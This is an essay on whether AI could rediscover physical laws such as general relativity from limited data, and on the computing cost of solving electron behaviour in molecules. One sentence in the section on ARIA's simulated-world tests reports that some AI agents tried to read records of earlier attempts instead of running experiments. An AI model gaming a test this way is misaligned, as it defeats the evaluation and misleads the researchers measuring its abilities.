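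Henry Cavendish solved this problem in 1798 with special equipment. He hung a rod with a small lead ball at each end from a thin wire, and placed lead balls of about 160 kilograms near the small ones. The heavy balls attracted the small ones, which twisted the wire slightly. He enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. When he swung the heavy balls round to the other side of the small ones, little else changed, so he could attribute the change in the twist to the heavy balls. titotal comments that such an experiment "cannot be conducted by accident".

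The evidence for general relativity was just as specialised. Astronomers had found that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves round by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts. (titotal gives 38, which was an early estimate.) Einstein's theory accounts for the whole discrepancy. It also predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers checked by photographing stars during an eclipse.

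Yudkowsky thinks people exaggerate how many such observations a good reasoner would need. In *Einstein's Speed* he imagines another Earth, where physicists add one "corrective factor" after another to Newton's theory before somebody unifies them into general relativity. The physicists then insist that nobody could have found general relativity from Mercury's orbit alone, because many makeshift theories also fit that orbit.

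Description length can settle part of this argument. A makeshift correction for Mercury's orbit might add only ten or twenty bits to Newton's theory, so Mercury alone can't justify a theory that is 1,000 bits longer. But the bending of light needs a second correction and the slowing of clocks in strong gravity needs a third, while general relativity covers all three. Yudkowsky's physicists are right if general relativity is much longer than Newton's theory and wrong if it is nearly as short. In both cases, a few different kinds of observation would do more to justify it than a million frames of the same apple.

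### Light, pixels and the cost of a camera

Several of titotal's readers thought an AI could learn far more from the light on the apple than from its fall. A frame records highlights, shadows and colours, and perhaps the bending of light in drops of water. An AI might use these to infer the laws of electromagnetism, then special relativity, in which nothing travels faster than light, and finally general relativity. Another reader argued that real apples and grass couldn't exist in a purely Newtonian world, because they depend on chemistry, and that an AI might work out which laws allow them to exist.

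titotal had prepared a trap for this kind of argument. The rebuttal included a picture of an apple and one of grass, and invited readers to deduce relativity from them. Near the end, titotal revealed that both were computer-generated, by software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that saw only the pictures would have to take this possibility seriously. One reader replied that even a drawing comes from somewhere, and that an AI could ask which universes contain beings who would draw an apple. That might point it towards universes with complicated chemistry, but it is a very indirect way to learn about gravity.

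Real photographs contain more physics than these pictures did, but a webcam loses most of it. It records only three numbers for the colour of each pixel, which isn't enough to reconstruct a spectrum. It also can't show that light has a finite speed, because light travels 5,000 kilometres between frames. Light would probably give the AI more theories to consider, but webcam footage would do little to show which was true.

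The readers' other main argument was that three frames, which hold 25 megabytes, seem to provide ample data to identify the laws of physics, which may fit in a few kilobytes. But a program in Solomonoff's method has to predict pixels, so it also needs rules that link the laws to what the camera records. These rules must specify how the lens and colour filters work, where the camera is and what is in front of it. Arbital explains why this can take more bits than the laws. Although a short program can print every possible book, picking out one particular book takes about as many bits as the book contains.

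One reader concluded that an ideal reasoner would give most of its probability to programs with a clumsier law and a simpler link to the pixels. Such a program might just move a red patch down a grid in increasingly large steps. Another reader thought the linking rules might fit in a megabyte, a small part of the video's 25 megabytes. But the rules should be judged by how much they compress the video, and much of it is either random sensor noise, which no theory can predict, or a repeat of the previous frame, which the moving-patch program predicts equally well.

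If the physical description takes a megabyte (eight million bits) more than the moving patch and saves 100,000 bits on each new scene, it would need 80 different scenes to make up the difference. Three frames of one apple amount to little more than one scene. A day of varied video could easily be enough, since the same laws and the same camera would account for all of it. That would favour real physics over moving patches, but it would do little to favour Einstein over Newton, because both need the same description of the camera.

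The forum discussion *Frugality and working from finite data* gives an extreme hypothetical case. One theory forbids an event, and another gives it an even chance of happening somewhere in the part of the universe we could ever observe. If the event never happens, a perfect reasoner who has observed that entire region gains only one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds of the first theory relative to the second.

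Gravity is different, because people have made observations that separate Newton's theory from Einstein's. titotal accepts that an AI with the same experimental results could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did, and researchers have begun to test how close today's AI models can come to rediscovering relativity. The AI in Yudkowsky's example could only watch, but one that could choose its next measurement would stop studying the apple and work out where the two theories disagree most, which might lead it to Mercury. It would need accurate instruments or old records, because Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's prediction by less than half an arcsecond a year.

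## Rediscovering physics from old texts and simulated orbits

Researchers can test whether an AI would have found general relativity by training a model without the theory and seeing whether it comes up with it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the Chinese newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), he suggested training a large language model only on what people knew up to 1911, then checking whether it could find the theory that Einstein completed in 1915. The model would have much more to work with than three frames of a falling apple, since astronomers had already published the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

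The choice of year makes the test easier than it looks. In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. This led him to the equivalence principle, which says that gravity and steady acceleration are equivalent, and he included it in the review. By the end of 1911 he had also published a first estimate of how far the Sun bends starlight, 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct figure. A model that had read these papers would only have to finish the theory Einstein had begun. A cut-off of 1906 would also test whether the model could come up with the equivalence principle itself.

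In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues proposed a more general procedure, the Einstein Test. Developers submit their system's design and training methods to a team of testers. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and assembles everything people knew before it, and the testers check that the system has no other source of knowledge. The testers may explain which problems puzzled scientists at the time, but they must not point to clues whose importance became obvious only later. The system can also ask for experiments, and the testers supply the results if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them. Otherwise the system may propose another approach, which the testers must carry out.

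The system passes if its answer is equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it, and a confident wrong answer ends the attempt. Einstein would have failed by this standard in 1913, when he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published ten equations for gravity that turned out to be wrong. They had come very close to the right equations and discarded them by mistake, so a pass-or-fail grade would miss much progress. The proposers have also not settled how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce or how much time it gets.

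### Models that have read only old books

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which he posted online as mhla, describes a version with 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. After the model's general training, Hla trained it on physics texts of the period and then on following instructions. Finally, he used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to encourage discoveries.

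He described to the model several phenomena that physicists of the time could have observed. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light carries its energy in separate packets. The model once replied that light splits into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea, but it didn't develop this further. Hla also gave it the closed-lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. 张 reports that the model mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related. It can also take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, perhaps 1,500 words, so a long derivation would hardly have fit.

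In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. General relativity was in print by then, but later inventions, such as Alan Turing's theoretical computer of 1936, can still serve as tests. In an early trial, they showed models of this kind some short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing a hundred attempts at each problem. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, given a function that shifts each letter of a message five places along the alphabet, the 13-billion-parameter model changed a plus to a minus to make a function that shifts them back. Larger models did better, but the improvement was slow.

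Later knowledge also leaked in. An earlier version of the model could list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president in the 1930s, and the 13-billion-parameter model had picked up some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Libraries sometimes misdate books, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones. When Levine and colleagues used newer AI systems to transcribe scanned pages, the systems sometimes inserted modern facts. A modern footnote on curved space in a Victorian geometry book would be much harder to spot than a leak about Roosevelt, and it could ruin a test of whether a model can rediscover relativity.

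*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for leaks that uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model answers correctly about an event after its cut-off, something has probably leaked. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because a weak model also fails to recall events in its training data. Possible leaks cast more doubt on a model's success at rediscovering physics than on its failure, since leaked hints would have made the test easier.

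The failures so far don't tell us much either, because the models are weak. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. ChatGPT made frequent mistakes in school physics even though it was trained on modern textbooks, so we shouldn't expect a model of that standard to discover relativity. A 1911 cut-off would leave even less text, and much of it would be in poor condition. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Levine and colleagues have also used mainly English text so far, whereas Einstein wrote his papers in German.

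Spending more on computers alone would therefore probably not produce a model that has read nothing written after 1911 and is as capable as today's best models. Developers would also need either ways for the model to learn more from each page or artificial training material with no modern physics in it.

### Predicting orbits without a law of force

Researchers can avoid the problems with old books by generating data from a law they already know. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws. They wrote each one as a sequence of a thousand positions, taken at intervals of a week or six months, and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the next position. The 109-million-parameter model's predictions for solar systems it had never seen accounted for over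 99.99% of the variation in position.

Someone could predict a planet's orbit as Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century, by knowing that planets travel in ellipses, without knowing what moves them. Newton's law of force explains the ellipses and also applies to cannonballs and tides. The researchers took the following steps to test whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law.

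1. They trained it a little further, this time to give the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. If it already kept track of what the force depends on, it should have needed only a few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions of the rest were poor.
2. They trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems.
3. They ran symbolic regression on its answers. This is a computer search through combinations of mathematical symbols for a formula that fits a set of numbers, in this case the predicted force for given masses and distances.

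Newton's formula is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers repeated the search on five samples, each containing many solar systems, and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. They also applied the search to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law from every sample.

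The transformer probably had no law of force at all. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when no formula fits well, so the five formulas don't show that the transformer held five false theories of gravity. Three of them leave out distance, and in each of those three the strongest possible force is less than twice the weakest. The Sun pulls about 6,000 times as hard on a planet at Mercury's distance as on an equally massive one at Neptune's.

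The comparison was also a little unfair, because calculating the force requires the planet's mass, and only the comparison model received it. Even Newton could have learned very little about the mass from these positions, since a planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, for the same reason that heavy and light apples fall together. But he could have assumed an average mass and still got the effect of distance right, which the transformer did not.

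One possible explanation is that the researchers rounded positions to a grid with cells about 2.1 million kilometres wide. If a planet's next weekly position is predicted by extending a straight line through the last two, the Sun's pull makes the prediction wrong by about one cell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and by less than a twentieth of a cell at Jupiter's. A learner can hardly detect the force from a few weeks of such coarse positions, but the elliptical shape is quite clear over a whole orbit.

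*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, argues that the assumptions built into a transformer influence what it learns about the world. An earlier result supports this. In 2023, as Vafa and colleagues point out, researchers did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits using a neural network with his laws of motion built in, though that left the network much less to discover.

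Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they asked one of these models to reconstruct the board, it sometimes put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its reconstructed board were often the same as those on the real one. In those cases, the model had recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal next moves. A superintelligence trained only to predict might have the same gaps, but one that also aimed to build models that work in new situations would have a reason to look for the underlying law. The study shows that accurate predictions, even on new examples of the same kind, aren't enough to prove that a model has found that law.

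### Did relativity require a leap?

The transformer had an enormous amount of data but did not learn the law behind it. Einstein had almost no data that contradicted Newton. In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) argues that large language models (LLMs) could not have invented general relativity for this reason. In his view, AI has mastered induction (finding a general rule in many examples) and is quickly mastering deduction (working out what follows from a rule), but it lacks abduction (inventing a new explanation for something surprising).

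By Einstein's time, experimenters had shown to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all materials equally. The only known discrepancy with Newton's theory was in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A program that improves a theory by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce, and it might well have patched the theory with something like Vulcan. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. Objects the physicist releases seem to fall together, whatever they are made of, exactly as they would under gravity. Zahavy thinks Einstein could make this leap because he could mentally simulate the physical experience. An LLM has only words, and Zahavy calls it "structurally incapable" of the same leap.

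However, Zahavy concedes that an AI might notice that Newton's theory conflicts with the physics of light, much as it finds a bug in a program. He also grants that, given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, it could plausibly derive general relativity, and that it might have caught the error that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years. The equivalence principle was in print by 1911, so a model could pass Hassabis's test without making the leap that Zahavy considers impossible for it.

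Zahavy is right that the observations gave little reason to replace Newton's theory, but Einstein had another reason. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, which contradicts special relativity's rule that nothing travels faster than light. An AI could have used this contradiction to decide where to look, but the contradiction didn't determine the answer. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström resolved it with a different theory, in which the Sun doesn't bend starlight. His theory also gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, while Einstein's gave the right one, so an AI that could work out both theories in an afternoon could have rejected Nordström's using old astronomical records. A fast enough reasoner may not need good intuition about which idea to pursue if it can pursue a thousand, as long as the right one is among them.

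It's also unclear whether the idea has to come from imagined physical sensations. Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, but this is evidence about how one person thought. Zahavy himself proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in, where a system could cut the lift's cable and see what happens. His argument is therefore about language models, and a superintelligence needn't be only a language model. Mullainathan called an AI's May 2026 disproof of an Erdős conjecture a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

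### Prediction in place of theory

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the lack of an AI Einstein in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* They argue that researchers have mostly not been trying to build one. In their account, physics began with predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did when they used calendars to forecast events in the sky. Equations that fit the data came later, like Kepler's, followed by theories built on general principles, like Newton's and Einstein's. AI has moved in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON and Eureqa searched data for explicit equations, while the most celebrated recent systems, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, predict very accurately without giving any equation.

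They sort discoveries into new solutions or predictions, new laws, and new principles or kinds of mathematics, as in general relativity. By July 2026 they knew of AI discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third. They attribute this to judgement rather than creativity. A computer can easily generate new ideas, but a good physicist can also judge which ones are worth years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they do this, so AI models have little to learn from. Training also pushes language models towards the consensus of a field, whereas Einstein worked for years on an idea that few others shared.

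Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that their history is only approximate. Ptolemy's astronomy also had principles, such as the perfection of circles, and James Clerk Maxwell arrived at his equations for electromagnetism with the help of imaginary vortices that physicists later discarded. They also say that the trend in AI reflects what researchers have chosen to build, so it is weak evidence of what an AI built to find principles could do. It isn't surprising that no AI has yet introduced a new principle, because physicists have done so perhaps a few times a century, and AI systems have been capable of original research for only a few years.

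### Larger models in invented worlds

Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Since no book describes these laws, a tester can use the most capable model available, with all its modern mathematics, without worrying that a footnote in its training data reveals them. Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built such a test at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that they put AI agents into five simulated worlds, one each for physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology and cause and effect. Each world had about five rules unlike those on Earth. The agents had three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to propose hypotheses, run experiments and submit a theory.

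Scores rose sharply with models released over the previous six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the world of cause and effect. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the cause-and-effect world but only two in chemistry. Neither found more than three of the five rules in physics, genetics or ecology. The scoring was generous in counting the best of three attempts and not penalising wrong rules, but it gave no credit for partly correct ones. In early trials some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA blocked their access.

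These results are better evidence about advanced AI than the failures of Machina Mirabilis or the orbital transformer, because the models are far more capable and could choose their own experiments. They suggest that a model's ability to find unfamiliar laws can improve quickly. They don't show how much better models are than people at this, because ARIA gave no scores for human scientists in the same worlds. People had also thought of the rules themselves and could describe them in existing terms. A closer parallel to general relativity would be a world whose simplest description needs mathematics that the model has never seen.

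If AI systems passed tests like that and also rediscovered relativity, but still produced no comparable theory of the real world, Shalyt and colleagues would conclude that some of the difficulty lies in physics itself. The remaining theories might be too complicated, or impossible to test. They think short laws are most likely where a scientist can study one scale at a time, as astronomers can predict a planet's orbit without knowing its chemistry. In many materials, the way electrons interact prevents this, and accurate prediction without a simple explanation may be the best anyone can do there.

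## Calculating how electrons behave in molecules

In 1926, Erwin Schrödinger published the law that governs electrons. leplen complained in 2013 that working out what this law implies for most molecules takes more computation than anyone has. An AI's skill at inferring laws wouldn't help here because the law is already known, so molecules are a good test of how much intelligence helps when computation is the limiting factor.

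For a molecule with N electrons, the equation is

HΨ = EΨ

The wavefunction Ψ gives a number for every possible arrangement of the electrons, and the square of its size gives the probability of that arrangement. H is a recipe for adding up the energy, and E is the total. Chemists mostly want the lowest possible E, the ground-state energy. By comparing it for different positions of the atoms, they can work out which shape a molecule takes, how much energy a reaction releases and roughly how fast it goes. In suitable units,

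H = −½ Σᵢ ∇ᵢ² + Σᵢ V(rᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ 1/|rᵢ − rⱼ|

The first sum is the energy of the electrons' motion, the second of their attraction to the atomic nuclei, and the third of the repulsion between every pair of electrons. Without the third sum, a chemist could solve the equation for one electron at a time. But the repulsion makes each electron's likely position depend on where all the others are, so Ψ has to cover every combination of positions.

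Suppose a chemist records Ψ on a coarse grid with ten points along each axis. One electron can be at any of 1,000 points, so its table has 1,000 entries. Two electrons need a million entries, the ten electrons of a water molecule need 10^30, and 17 electrons need more entries than the Earth has atoms. Real methods use much more compact tables, but the size of an exact table still grows exponentially with the number of electrons.

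### Approximations and what more computing buys

The simplest common approximation, Hartree–Fock, treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others. It misses how electrons avoid one another from moment to moment. Coupled cluster theory starts from the Hartree–Fock answer and adds corrections in which one, two, three or more electrons move to other orbitals at once. The version that chemists usually treat as the accuracy standard for ordinary molecules includes single and double moves and estimates the triple ones. Its computing time grows as about N^7, where N is the size of the molecule, so a molecule twice as large takes about 128 times as long.

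Density functional theory avoids the wavefunction. It uses only the electron density ρ, which says how much electronic charge there is at each point in space. On the coarse grid above, the density of a water molecule needs 1,000 numbers instead of 10^30. In the 1960s Pierre Hohenberg, Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham showed that the density is in principle enough, because the ground-state energy is

E₀ = min over ρ of { ∫ V(r) ρ(r) dr + F[ρ] }

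F is the universal functional, a rule that turns an electron density into an energy and is the same for every molecule. Nobody has a practical formula for all of it. Chemists have to approximate one part, the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for how electrons avoid one another. With the simpler approximations, the amount of computation grows roughly as N^3.

Chemists aim for errors below about 1 kcal/mol, known as chemical accuracy. An error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier makes the predicted speed at room temperature wrong by a factor of about five. According to *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025), researchers have spent over 60 years looking for a general functional with chemical accuracy, and they still choose among hundreds that fall short. As a result, computer searches for new drugs and materials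 send too many bad candidates to the laboratory.

How much a faster computer helps depends on how steeply a method's running time rises with the size of the molecule. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could handle a molecule about 2.7 times larger if running time grows as the seventh power of size, or 10 times larger if it grows as the cube.

| Method | Cost for N particles | Gain from 1,000 times the computing | Gain from a million times the computing |
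|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 2^N | 10 more particles | 20 more particles |
| Coupled cluster | N^7 | 2.7 times the size | 7.2 times the size |
| Density functional theory | N^3 | 10 times the size | 100 times the size |

leplen therefore argued that if the AI's best method is coupled cluster or a standard density functional, a physicist can calculate how large a system it can handle, how accurately and at what cost. For example, leplen described a 6,000-atom structure as 10 to 100 times larger than a typical simulation. At N^3 it would cost between a thousand and a million times as much as usual, and at N^7 between ten million and 10^14 times as much.

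By this reasoning, an AI with a large advantage would need better methods as well as more computers. leplen was much more willing to accept that an AI might find new ways to solve such equations than that it would "get nanotechnology". The narrower claim is plausible because the exponents depend on the method, and chemists have already found ways to lower some of them. Some versions of coupled cluster treat distant electrons only roughly, since they hardly affect one another, and in large molecules the computing time for these versions grows far more slowly.

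### Can a slow calculation replace an experiment?

leplen also doubted that an AI without a laboratory could tell which approximations to trust. The participant who replied that slow exact calculations could do the checking was thinking of an exact formula for the motion of many bodies under gravity, which leplen had treated as essentially the same problem. That formula traces the orbits of point masses and doesn't solve the Schrödinger equation. The reply survives this mix-up, though, because an exact method for electrons also exists. It considers every way of filling the available orbitals, and becomes unaffordable beyond about two dozen electrons.

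Chemists check coupled cluster against exact results for very small molecules, then check density functionals against coupled cluster for somewhat larger ones. For molecules where every method that is practical to run is an approximation, the slower method used as the reference may be wrong too.

This happened with cytochrome P450, an enzyme that helps the body break down drugs. Chemists had published reference energies for simplified models of its active site using the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a method many of them treat as a benchmark for difficult molecules. Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, recalculated the energies with a different method and found that two of the references were too high by at least 31.8 and 22.1 millihartrees, or about 20 and 14 kcal/mol. Their own DMRG runs showed that such errors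 can arise when a run gets stuck in a higher-energy state but still passes a strict test of whether its answer has stopped changing.

They could show this without an experiment. If a calculation produces an actual wavefunction, the energy of that wavefunction mathematically can't be lower than the true ground-state energy of the same model, so the lower of two such energies must be closer to the true value. New DMRG calculations then agreed with the lower energies to within half a millihartree.

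The cross-check in the 2013 reply therefore works somewhat beyond the range of exact methods, and an AI could run such checks routinely. But the rule shows only that the higher answer is wrong, not how close the lower one is to the correct value. It also can't show whether the simplified model leaves out something that matters in the real enzyme.

### Worst cases and the molecules found in nature

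Schuch and Verstraete (2007) proved in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* that no fast general method for computing the exact universal functional exists, unless computer scientists are badly wrong about which problems are hard. An AI that discovered such a method could calculate exact energies with as little computation as density functional theory uses.

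P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows only as some power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which an ordinary computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but may not be able to find one quickly. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP. A quantum computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a QMA problem, but probably can't quickly solve the hardest ones. The proof links these problems to electrons in four steps.

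1. It starts from a grid of interacting quantum spins (tiny magnets). Earlier work had proved that finding the lowest energy of such grids is as hard as any problem in QMA.
2. It replaces the varied interactions with a single standard one, by inserting extra spins in strong magnetic fields. All the details of the original problem are now in the magnetic field at each site.
3. It shows that electrons hopping around a grid and repelling each other strongly can behave like these spins, and that a suitable V in the Schrödinger equation produces such a grid.
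4. It shows that someone who could compute F quickly could also find the grid's lowest energy quickly, because only an easy search over densities would remain.

A fast method for F would therefore solve every problem in QMA. But no molecule has a separately adjusted magnetic field at every site. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) has a hardness proof that doesn't need such fields, but it restricts the electrons to a chosen set of orbitals and leaves open whether the functional is still hard to compute for densities that are real ground states. The 2007 proof requires greater accuracy as the system grows, and Schuch and Verstraete acknowledge that much lower accuracy is usually enough in practice.

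They also proved that Hartree–Fock, the crude starting point for coupled cluster, is NP-complete, meaning as hard in the worst case as anything in NP. Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete (2013), in *The computational complexity of density functional theory*, reached the same conclusion about density functional theory with an approximate functional. Yet chemists run both methods every day, so we can infer little about typical molecules from a proof about worst cases. There may also be a physical reason why the worst cases matter little. If even a quantum computer couldn't find the ground state of some contrived material, a real sample probably wouldn't settle into that state in a reasonable time either, and chemists would have little use for its energy.

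Two later papers look at ordinary chemistry. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) concludes that nobody has yet found evidence that quantum computers would be exponentially better at calculating ground-state energies across chemistry as a whole. *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (2024) discusses the conjecture that the best approximations on ordinary computers need only polynomial time. It gives strong support for polynomial growth in computing time as the system gets larger, because electrons mostly affect their neighbours, but weaker support for polynomial growth as the allowed error gets smaller.

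The best-known possible exception is the iron–molybdenum cofactor, the cluster of atoms where certain bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers often use a model of it with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals to estimate what quantum computers could do. There are more than 10^35 ways to place the electrons, and one earlier classical calculation was off by about 63 kcal/mol. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the model's energy classically with an uncertainty of about 1.25 kcal/mol.

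Zhai and colleagues succeeded because they realised that each low-energy state is fairly simple, and that the difficulty lies in ranking so many of them. The spins of the metal atoms can point up or down in 35 relevant patterns, and the remaining electrons can be arranged in many ways within each pattern, which gives 78,750 starting configurations. They screened all of these with Hartree–Fock, ranked the best with increasingly accurate forms of coupled cluster, and used the most computationally demanding methods on only a few. They also let electrons of opposite spin occupy different orbitals, which made their DMRG calculations much more accurate for the same amount of computation.

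The DMRG calculations took about 2.8 million processor-core hours. Zhai and colleagues extrapolated from their results to the final energy. They estimate that getting within 1 kcal/mol without extrapolating would take about 4 billion core hours, nearly 1,500 times as many. People devised these extrapolations, and a superintelligence might find better shortcuts. However, no formal theory guarantees that the extrapolations are accurate. The model also omits many of the real cofactor's orbitals, as well as the movements of the surrounding protein.

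### Hassabis's conjecture

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) conjectured that any pattern found or generated in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm". This is a much stronger claim than that most molecules are manageable. If he is right, the exponential growth in the computation needed to solve the Schrödinger equation isn't a serious barrier for an AI that can learn from enough examples.

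Hassabis gave his reasons in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. He argues that most things in nature, from mountains to planetary orbits, have a stable structure that has survived over time, so they should contain patterns a neural network can learn. Training compresses the results of an enormous amount of computing into a model, which then narrows the search in each new case. The board game Go has about 10^170 positions, but DeepMind's AlphaGo needed to consider only the moves its network rated as plausible. AlphaFold did something similar for the shapes of proteins. Hassabis also mentions video models that have learned how liquids flow and how shadows fall from a few billion videos.

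Go is a poor example because people invented it. Proteins are a better one, but evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, which may make them unusually predictable. The electrons in a new superconductor haven't been through any such selection. Computing in advance also requires data to learn from. AlphaFold had about 150,000 known protein structures, but there is no comparable collection of accurate energies for molecules like the iron–molybdenum cofactor. Hassabis himself suspects that some problems can't be solved in a practical time without something like a quantum computer.

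Taken literally, the conjecture also covers quantum computers, since they are part of nature. A large one could find the factors of huge numbers using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. A classical learner could predict its answers efficiently only if there were a fast classical way to factor numbers, which most computer scientists doubt.

Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) describes what a convincing counterexample would look like. Google has built quantum chips that produce random-looking lists of bits that no classical computer could generate in a reasonable time. According to the essay, these don't qualify because a second run gives a list that looks unrelated to the first, so there is no pattern to predict. A counterexample needs a measurable quantity that a quantum computer can calculate efficiently, that a quantum experiment can check, and that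 is hard for a classical computer to calculate for typical settings of the system, not only for a few contrived ones. Even a large set of examples may not help a classical learner predict such a quantity.

The essay credits Google with first demonstrating such a quantity, which measures how a disturbance spreads through a random quantum circuit. This refutes Hassabis only if a pattern that engineers produce in a laboratory counts as "generated in nature". A natural material with the same properties would refute him more clearly, though someone might still discover a faster classical method. In December 2025, the essay listed the iron–molybdenum cofactor among problems beyond the best classical methods, and Zhai and colleagues published their estimate the following month.

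An AI could use a quantum computer too, but that might not give it much of an advantage. Koh and colleagues compared the costs of quantum and classical computing for seven difficult molecular models, assuming an optimistic price of $7,000 an hour for a quantum computer large enough for the calculations. Classical computing was cheaper for six of them. For the seventh, the iron–molybdenum cofactor, the cheaper option depended on which classical method they used and how they extrapolated.

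### Functionals learned from data

People are already using AI to look for better approximations. Luise and colleagues describe Skala, a neural network from Microsoft that replaces the usual exchange-correlation formula and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. They trained version 1.1 on about 400,000 energy differences. They calculated most of these with methods about as accurate as coupled cluster, using slow calculations in place of experiments, as the 2013 reply suggested.

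They tested Skala on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, after removing from the training data any test molecules with more than two atoms. Skala's weighted average error was 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for the best conventional functional in their comparison and 6.4 for B3LYP, one of the most popular. Skala is only modestly more accurate than the best conventional functional, but functionals of that type take three to six times as long to evaluate. Skala also reached chemical accuracy when predicting the energy needed to break 183 small molecules into atoms, with an average error of 0.92 kcal/mol.

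Skala's accuracy varies with how closely a problem resembles its training data. On a set of randomly assembled artificial molecules, its error was 2.6 kcal/mol, while every conventional functional in the comparison had an error above 14. However, Skala's training data included similar structures. On problems where approximate functionals wrongly make an electron repel itself, its error was 12.7, compared with 8.7 for the best conventional functional. It also did worse than B3LYP at comparing different forms of a 60-atom carbon molecule, with an error of 8.2 against 2.4.

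More training data fixed some of Skala's early faults. It predicted the shapes of molecules no better than fairly crude functionals until Luise and colleagues added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules to its training data. When they trained it only on the energies needed to break up molecules, it mostly violated a known rule about the electrons' kinetic energy, but with the full training data it obeyed the rule even though they hadn't built it in. This is more encouraging than the orbital transformer's failure to learn Newton's law, although obeying one rule doesn't show that the network has found the exact functional.

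*Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) tested the unchanged model on crystals, although its reported training data contained only molecules and atoms. For 13 forms of ice, its average error in the energy that holds the crystal together was about 0.3 kcal/mol per molecule. But in a separate test of ten solids, it consistently underestimated the spacing between atoms. The model therefore works for some materials unlike those in its training data, but not reliably enough for an engineer to use its results without checking them.

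A more intelligent system might learn more from the same data, but data on the hardest molecules are scarce. Luise and colleagues say that Skala needs far more examples containing transition metals such as iron. They expect molecules in which several arrangements of the electrons compete to be particularly difficult, because producing accurate training energies for them is an unsolved problem.

Machine-learned force fields are faster still. They predict the energy and forces directly from the positions of the atoms, without calculating anything about electrons, so they can simulate far larger systems. Researchers usually train them on density functional calculations, and Luise and colleagues point out that they then inherit the functional's errors. A learned functional has an advantage over a force field on unfamiliar molecules because the known equations still give most of the energy. Researchers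 can also combine the two by training a functional on slow calculations, then training a force field on the functional's results.

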